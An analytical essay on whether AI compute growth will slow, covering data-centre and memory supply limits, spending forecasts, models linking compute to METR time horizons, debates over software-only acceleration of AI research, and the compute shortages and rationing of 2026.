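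Construction has also been quick. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site, with more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030. But by mid-2026 Epoch AI was projecting 3.7 million H100 equivalents there by January 2028, though the site had no working capacity yet. The longest delay in the table is still untested, because no single developer has come close to spending $300 billion on compute in a year.

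### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This growth can't continue, because chips and methods improve while a run is under way.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An earlier start gives the run more time but commits it to older hardware and methods. Epoch AI puts improvement in methods at threefold a year and in computing power per dollar at 1.35-fold, which multiply to 4.05-fold. In a simple version of the trade-off, the value of a run that lasts T years is proportional to

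T × 4.05^(−T)

This is greatest at T = 1 / ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years (8.6 months), the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. A two-year run would achieve less than half as much. If the trend since 2020 continues, the longest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If training compute grows 4.8-fold a year, close to the recent rate, and longer runs account for 1.4-fold of that, growth without longer runs would be 4.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.4-fold a year. Over three years, compute would then grow 40-fold instead of 111-fold. Developers could make up the difference by putting more chips on each run, and they have room to do so because their final runs use so little of their compute. The limit on run length also loosens if progress slows. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, the best run length would be about 17 months, so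 a developer in a stall would have good reason to train for longer.

### What happens when spending stops rising

The philosopher Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowing from 2027. Nesov expects it slightly later and bases his argument on spending. He compares the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The planned cluster is about 160 times as fast, which works out to 3.55-fold growth a year. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest. A leading training cluster cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and the Abilene site was to cost $22 billion to $28 billion.

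On the same trend, a cluster would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as the amount each dollar buys, which rises 1.4-fold a year. The leading cluster in 2028 would be about 2,000 times as fast as the one in 2022. At the slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

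Readers of the essay objected that chip prices include a large profit for Nvidia, which would shrink if demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that even if this saved 60 per cent of a cluster's cost, the saving would happen only once and would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter expected chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, which together give 1.56-fold growth a year. At that rate the same increase would take about 17 years. Both calculations leave growth far below its present rate.

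### Current growth and spending plans

There is little sign of a slowdown so far. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new computing capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, which means doubling about every nine months. The hints of slower growth may reflect a lull between product generations, since Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months between 2019 and 2025, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found.

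The money behind this growth comes largely from hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their spending on buildings and equipment at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts on average expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then almost no growth until 2030. This levelling-off comes about a year earlier than the one in Nesov's argument.

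The table gives a rough estimate of what this would mean for compute. Companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year before. The table assumes that they buy compute in proportion to hyperscaler spending, that each dollar buys 35 per cent more compute every year, and that no chips are retired.

| Year | Hyperscaler spending ($ billion) | World AI compute at year's end (million H100 equivalents) | Growth during the year |
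|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 416 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 777 | 54 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 1,100 | 118 | 2.2-fold |
| 2028 | 1,200 | 212 | 1.8-fold |
| 2029 | 1,100 | 330 | 1.6-fold |
| 2030 | 1,200 | 502 | 1.5-fold |

The result for 2026 supports the method, because it implies that purchases of new compute grew 2.5-fold, the rate Epoch AI observed. By 2030 the total is 25 times as large as in 2025, but its growth has halved. Under the assumptions of the 2024 projection, one run could use about 26 per cent of the world's chips, or 130 million H100 equivalents, which is somewhat above the projection's middle estimate of 100 million. Flat spending after 2027 could therefore still allow a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, but growth would be much slower after that.

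A slowdown in compute growth would affect the leading developers before the world as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15 to 20 per cent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If both quadrupled their compute every year while the world followed the path in the table, they would need 90 to 120 per cent of all AI compute by the end of 2028. Their growth would have to fall towards the world's rate before then, though Epoch AI does not expect a sudden limit.

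This timing depends on analysts' forecasts, which have recently been far too low. Their average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). But to keep purchases of compute growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to rise 85 per cent a year. It would reach nearly $5 trillion in 2029, between 4 and 5 per cent of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

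Hyperscalers can no longer pay for such increases with the cash from their operations. That cash has been growing about 23 per cent a year and their capital spending about 70 per cent, according to Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, and Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares.

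Lenders have so far filled the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of it pays for TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 per cent interest. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 per cent, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment.

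The deal is evidence against Edelman and Ho's view that investors wait for each result, and Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But Anthropic's revenue then rose to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, so disappointing sales have not yet tested the deal. If sales did disappoint, Broadcom would have to cover losses just as demand for its products fell. Smaller companies may already find borrowing harder. The Information called capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from three specialist cloud companies.

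Even with willing lenders, electricity would eventually limit how much compute the money could buy. Nvidia's chief executive has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs up to $50 billion. At that price, the $5.4 trillion in the table for 2026 to 2030 would pay for about 108 gigawatts, if all of it went on AI. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that supplying more than about 100 gigawatts in the United States would take an unprecedented effort. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Transmission lines typically take about ten years.

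### Dependence on Taiwan

All these projections depend on TSMC continuing to produce and expand. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors and joins them to their memory, a step called packaging, so Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of chip supply was largely an estimate of TSMC's growth. Losing Taiwan's factories would cut off the supply of both processors and packaging. Memory makers elsewhere could keep producing, but most of their high-bandwidth memory would have no processors to be packaged with.

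On the spending path above, world AI compute would quadruple from 54 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 212 million at the end of 2028. If Taiwan's output stopped at the end of 2026 and factories elsewhere could supply a tenth of the planned chips, the total would reach only about 70 million, and growth would fall from a doubling each year to about 14 per cent a year. If they could supply three-tenths, the total would reach about 101 million, slightly less than half of what companies had planned. Both totals would be lower if many existing chips failed.

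Compute would keep growing for a short time as companies installed chips they had already bought. Epoch AI roughly estimates that chips often take three to six months to go from sale to use.

Recovery would take far longer. Edelman and Ho estimate that a new advanced factory takes four to five years, so replacements begun in early 2027 would probably open in 2031 or 2032. TSMC's plant in Arizona was expected to take about three years to build, not counting permits and other preparation. Packaging plants need specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. Factories already under construction outside Taiwan would shorten the gap if enough packaging capacity was also available outside Taiwan.

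## What slower compute growth would do to AI capability

Slower growth in compute would limit both the size of training runs and the experiments researchers use to find better algorithms. The effect on capability depends largely on whether AI systems could soon find such algorithms without extra hardware.

### A model that links capability to compute

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker set out the most explicit model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025. It has two equations. One makes METR's time horizon, Y, depend on effective compute:

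Y = F(A × C)

where C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is some unspecified function. The other describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, E is experimental compute, and β and λ are positive constants. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find after the easy ones. The equation leaves out researchers because the model treats compute, rather than labour, as the limit on algorithmic progress.

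The main result follows in four steps. "Growth rate" means the exponential rate, so halving it turns a yearly quadrupling into a yearly doubling.

1. The growth rate of A × C is the growth rate of A plus that of C. If a 1 per cent rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε per cent, then growth of Y = ε × (growth of A + growth of C).
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When E grows steadily, A settles at the rate that keeps this fraction constant, so growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
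3. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.
4. From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so ε × (1 + λ/β) must have been constant too. If it stays constant, horizon growth remains proportional to compute growth.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. These values make the multiplier in step 3 about 0.89, so horizons grow almost as fast as compute. Better algorithms account for nearly half of that growth, but in this model algorithms improve steadily only because experimental compute keeps growing.

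Adding the number of researchers to the second equation changes the result only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

### A test on two families of models

If ε is constant, models built with the same algorithms should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot of horizon against training compute. Families built with different algorithms should have lines of the same slope. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores.

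A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the 30 data points (R² = 0.906) after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level. The points flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest one. When the researchers counted only the compute that a model with the ideal balance of size and training text would have needed to reach the same loss, R² rose to 0.949. With the slope they found, ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold if algorithms stay the same.

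Two model families are a small sample, and the researchers do not call the result decisive. The result also supports only the first equation. The algorithms within each family were the same, so the comparison can't show whether finding better ones takes more experimental compute.

### Forecasts under slower growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They forecast that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than if the trend had continued.

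Longer horizons are delayed more because developers have more progress left to make when growth slows. A one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability arrives only two years later. But if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, each further gain takes more compute than the last, and that delay grows to seven years.

Newer data allow a shorter calculation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its mid-2026 task set. A work month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings above 16 hours.

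| Growth rate of compute | Horizon doubles every | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| Halved | 8 months | 27 months |
| Cut to a quarter | 16 months | 54 months |

If hyperscalers' spending levels off as analysts expect, growth in world AI compute would fall from threefold in 2025 to 1.5-fold in 2030, which is 37 per cent of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. If capability growth slowed in proportion, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 11 months, which is still quick by most standards.

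A complete halt in compute growth needs a separate calculation, because Step 2 assumes that algorithmic progress has time to settle at its new rate. Settling takes months while compute is growing fast, but years once it stops. If β = 1, for illustration, and E is constant, the second equation makes A rise by the same amount each year rather than by the same percentage. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing 3.5-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would be 2.3 times its starting level after one year, 4.8 times after three and 7.3 times after five. A 16-hour horizon would lengthen to about 23 hours, 33 hours and 40 hours. The horizon would grow by 45 per cent in the first year but only 9 per cent in the fifth, so the halt would look like a slowdown at first and like a stall only later.

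### Horizons have sped up more than compute

The forecast relied on a seven-month doubling time, but horizons have since lengthened faster. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it calculated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. Some of the difference came from remeasurement, which made the trend line steeper. METR (2026) lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 per cent. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

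Individual measurements of time horizons are very uncertain. In January, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had few tasks long enough to tell the best models apart, and it often had to guess how long those tasks would take a person.

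The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

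Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This would make progress look too fast while models were crossing the easy range, but it can't explain the rapid growth since the best models passed 30 minutes.

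If the model is right, compute growth should have sped up as well. Horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's research and development compute had been growing at nearly the same rate. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold a year, so compute would have had to grow about that fast.

Research compute did not grow that fast. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose 1.8-fold in 2025, or about 2.4-fold in computing power if each dollar bought 35 per cent more. Spending plans have grown since. In late 2026, Epoch AI reported growth of threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, which would mean roughly fourfold and fivefold growth in computing power. Those figures include inference, so research compute may have grown faster or slower. Even so, more compute can explain only part of the acceleration.

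A change in how developers use compute probably explains some of the rest. Epoch AI found on three measures that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, started ahead of other models and then improved two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, built from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Reasoning models appeared just as developers began to use more compute for answering questions and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. Developers can shift compute into reinforcement learning only until it takes up much of the total. After that, further growth in reinforcement learning again depends on having more compute.

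In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests another cause of the jump. Anthropic may have trained Mythos, its most capable model of spring 2026, with an unusually large increase in compute that it could not repeat. The jump would then fit the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, but would be weak evidence about the future trend.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected most of those below.

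| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency |
|---|---|
| First phase of training, small models | 1.5-fold |
| First phase of training, frontier models | 2.5-fold |
| First phase of training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold |
| All phases, from time horizons | 3.5-fold (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 37) |
| All phases, 2026 estimate | 10-fold |

Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they usually calculate it as the improvement in capability that extra compute does not explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore causes an error in the estimate. Developers have disclosed little about their training compute since 2024.

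With ε at 0.45, a seven-month doubling requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. If training compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to supply all of that growth. The 3.5-fold estimate implies that they have supplied only about half of it, measured in doublings.

Some of the past progress may also depend on scale. The difference between small and frontier models in the table suggests that many better methods work best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

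capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there is too little compute to make use of the better algorithms. Capability then stagnates however many ideas researchers find.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation of the same evidence. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to be able to do them. With compute fixed, they would have reason to look for ways to get more from small runs, as university laboratories already do. We can't tell from past data how well that search would go, because frontier developers have never had to manage without growing compute.

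### Progress without more hardware

The main objection to the model is that AI systems could take over the search for better algorithms. Each improvement would make the AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, which would help them find the next. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how far this could go on fixed hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker exclude the possibility by assumption, leaving labour out of their main equation. They say their forecasts would hold only until such a process began.

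Critics reply that ideas need testing and that tests need chips. Davidson states their argument with a formula that economists use for factories:

speed of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 at present, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so progress has a maximum speed no matter how many AI researchers are added.

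| ρ | Maximum speed with compute fixed (present speed = 1) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | No limit |

Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has used an estimate of −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that software-only progress would soon die out.

Davidson thinks that AI research is less constrained than a factory and that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. He points out that economists have usually estimated ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousandfold. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small tests. As algorithms became more efficient, the same chips could also run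 more experiments at a given level of capability.

The main question is whether small experiments are enough to improve algorithms. If researchers have to test a method near the scale of the largest training runs, better algorithms don't let them run more of these tests, because the largest runs grow too. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell each year over the past decade, since training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from small tests. But the supply of chips was growing rapidly during that time, so it does not show that progress would continue with a fixed number of chips.

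Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. Averting a stall would take much less, because AI researchers would only have to find software improvements fast enough to keep capability rising.

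In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They inferred how easily each company could exchange one for the other from how strongly it shifted towards compute. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, where a value above 1 means that more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0 means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

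The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI labour and compute is 2.58 when measured with raw compute, so abundant AI labour could largely replace missing chips. The estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, when measured with the number of near-frontier experiments that the compute allowed. In that case, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The data are too poor to choose between these results. There are only 27 observations, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of about a tenth for OpenAI's final training runs suggests a very different ratio. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed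 over the years, the assumption could badly distort the second result.

In late 2026, it was still unclear whether compute bottlenecks would prevent software-only acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models such acceleration but deliberately leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute. In a July note on their paper, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote that the evidence for bottlenecks was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

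### The strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues ask when improvement would keep speeding up with human labour and compute held constant. Their condition is

return to research × r × 6.5 > 1

where r is the rise in research productivity from one extra ECI point. The figure of 6.5 is the number of points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if r exceeds about 15 per cent.

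One estimate of r, the productivity gain from each additional point of model capability, is about 9 per cent. In spring 2026 Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained some 16 points since early 2025. A gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold. The staff's figure is probably too high, which would put r further below the threshold, but r appears to be rising because each new model helps researchers more than the last one did. Below the threshold, progress continues but gradually slows unless other inputs grow.

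Surveys are a weak basis for this calculation. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey for its small sample, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging such effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that autumn that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their answer for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, the increase would exceed the threshold unless the newer model scored at least five points higher. But employees who write code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments to finish.

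### Evidence from inside the companies

AI already does much of the routine work in AI research. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude wrote 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, up from less than 5 per cent before the company introduced its coding agent. The share of code AI writes is a poor measure of its share of discoveries, so METR's investigation of Anthropic's overall pace is more informative.

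METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They very tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against Todd's explanation of the Mythos jump.

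The finding is strong evidence that progress need not stay proportional to training compute. If algorithms and compute contributed about equally before, and the whole acceleration came from algorithms, then they alone now produce progress at about 1.4 times the earlier total rate. Anthropic could in principle stop enlarging its training runs and still improve faster than in 2024, but only if its researchers and AI agents could keep finding better methods at the same speed without more chips. Anthropic's compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so METR could not observe what would happen without that growth.

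The evidence is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the material METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress within a year, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace.

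OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports rapid gains on real research work, though from a lower level. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The success rates by task length imply a 50 per cent horizon of at most a few hours on this work, far below METR's figures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that the horizon at 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend.

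METR found a similar weakness when it added longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by the models useful. Choosing which experiment to run matters most when compute is scarce, so poor judgement would be especially harmful in a stall.

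AI agents may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks only the apples within its reach. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times as fast in 82 successive steps. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version that was already very fast. The agents found some gains cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, whereas people kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1 per cent gain. This was one narrow task, and a more capable model may find improvements that its predecessor could not.

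AI researchers use chips to run coding agents as well as experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute. By that measure, agents make 70 units of compute as useful as 100, a 1.4-fold gain. Compute growing threefold a year would provide the same gain in about four months. If the supply of chips stopped growing, running more agents would leave fewer chips for experiments.

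## What the shortages of 2026 slowed

In 2026 AI developers wanted far more compute than they could get, so the year offers some evidence of what they cut first when chips are scarce. They limited how much paying users could use, closed one well-known product, and paid high prices for memory and old chips. Frontier models kept improving, but the supply of compute also kept growing all year, so 2026 is a poor guide to what would happen if that growth stopped.

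### From packaging to ordinary memory

The shortage moved from one component to the next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces its start to advanced packaging in late 2024, when four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) were using nearly all of TSMC's output. TSMC then expanded quickly. On Epoch AI's estimates, its packaging lines could process about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 at the end of 2025. (A wafer is the silicon disc that carries many chips.)

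More packaging meant more finished AI chips, and each one needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Newer chips also used more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the earlier H200. The four designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the second half of 2025 they were buying nearly all the HBM in the world. Processors were easier to get because the four used only about 12 per cent of advanced processor output that year and could outbid phone and PC makers for more.

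HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, stacked in layers. The same three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate both markets, and the capacity they devote to HBM can't produce ordinary DRAM. AI also increased demand for ordinary DRAM, because AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, need conventional processors to coordinate their work, and those processors need memory. Morgan Stanley estimates that agents need one conventional processor for every GPU, whereas chatbots need one for every 12, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*.

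The price of a common 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly five times that of a year earlier, but shipments rose only about 4 per cent from the previous quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of the total fell because ordinary DRAM revenue grew faster. Buyers of consumer electronics were among the first to go without, with phone and PC shipments falling by about 20 per cent, according to TechRadar.

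Higher memory prices have also made spending on data centres a worse measure of growth in compute. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that big cloud companies would increase capital spending by 98 per cent in 2026 and by another 50 per cent in 2027. It also forecast that memory and flash storage would take 47 per cent of the total in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. If spending in 2025 was 100, these figures leave about 105 in 2026 and only 95 in 2027 for everything else, including processors, buildings and power. If the forecast is right, a projection that assumes each dollar buys 35 per cent more compute every year will be too high for 2027.

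### Why new factories take years

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and that there are no shortcuts. A manufacturer must construct a building with extremely clean air, install machines that are in short supply, and adjust the process until enough of the chips work. Money can't remove all of these delays. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's production lines, including the lithography machines that print the circuits.

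Suppliers have also been cautious, because a factory that opens after demand has faded can ruin its owner, while a shortage raises the owner's profits. The five largest cloud companies roughly tripled their capital spending between 2024 and 2026, to more than $750 billion. About 50 of the largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, and networking and cooling equipment increased theirs by only half, and together they planned to invest less than a third as much as the cloud companies. TSMC's investment rose in dollars but fell from about half of its sales in 2022 to a third in 2026.

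SK hynix kept 80 per cent of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, and it expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 (SK hynix, 2026). It told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That claim includes orders still under negotiation, while signed long-term contracts cover a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix also gains when customers expect a long shortage, because they sign sooner and accept higher prices.

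Other forecasters agree that supply will stay tight but expect prices to rise more slowly. Counterpoint Research says that the main new memory factories will not start production until 2028. In November, TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 5 to 10 per cent in the first quarter of 2027 and no more than 5 per cent in each of the last two quarters (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Compounded over the year, its quarterly ranges give a rise of 8 to 31 per cent, starting from prices several times those of 2025.

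Chip designers can stretch the supply of HBM in the meantime. 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that some large customers, rumoured to include Nvidia, plan to use HBM stacks of eight layers instead of 12. The same number of memory layers would then make 50 per cent more stacks. Each stack would hold a third less if the layers stayed the same, but SK hynix says that denser layers will make up much of the difference. The company also told investors that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. Some of that demand may not be real, since buyers often ask for more than they need during a shortage.

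### How AI companies rationed compute

In March 2026 Anthropic began to limit access to its tools at busy times. It then changed its subscription plans, apparently to reduce use, and in April its service was down for about 30 minutes a day, or 2 per cent of the time. OpenAI shut its video generator, Sora, in March to free computing power for other work. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, stopped accepting new subscriptions for its coding assistant on 20 April.

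Anthropic kept its customers but gave them less at peak hours, GitHub favored existing subscribers over new ones, and OpenAI closed a product. Hindustan Times links all three decisions to scarce compute, though outages can have other causes and a company may close a product because it earns too little.

Rental prices also rose, and by late April an H100 cost about 30 per cent more to rent than it had in November 2025. Old chips normally lose value as better ones appear. If the rent had only followed the improvement in computing power per dollar, at 35 per cent a year, it would have fallen by about 12 per cent in those five months. Customers who couldn't get newer chips were bidding for the H100, which was launched in 2022. By then Amazon had nearly sold out of capacity on its Trainium2 chips, and customers had reserved much of Trainium4, which was not due until 2027.

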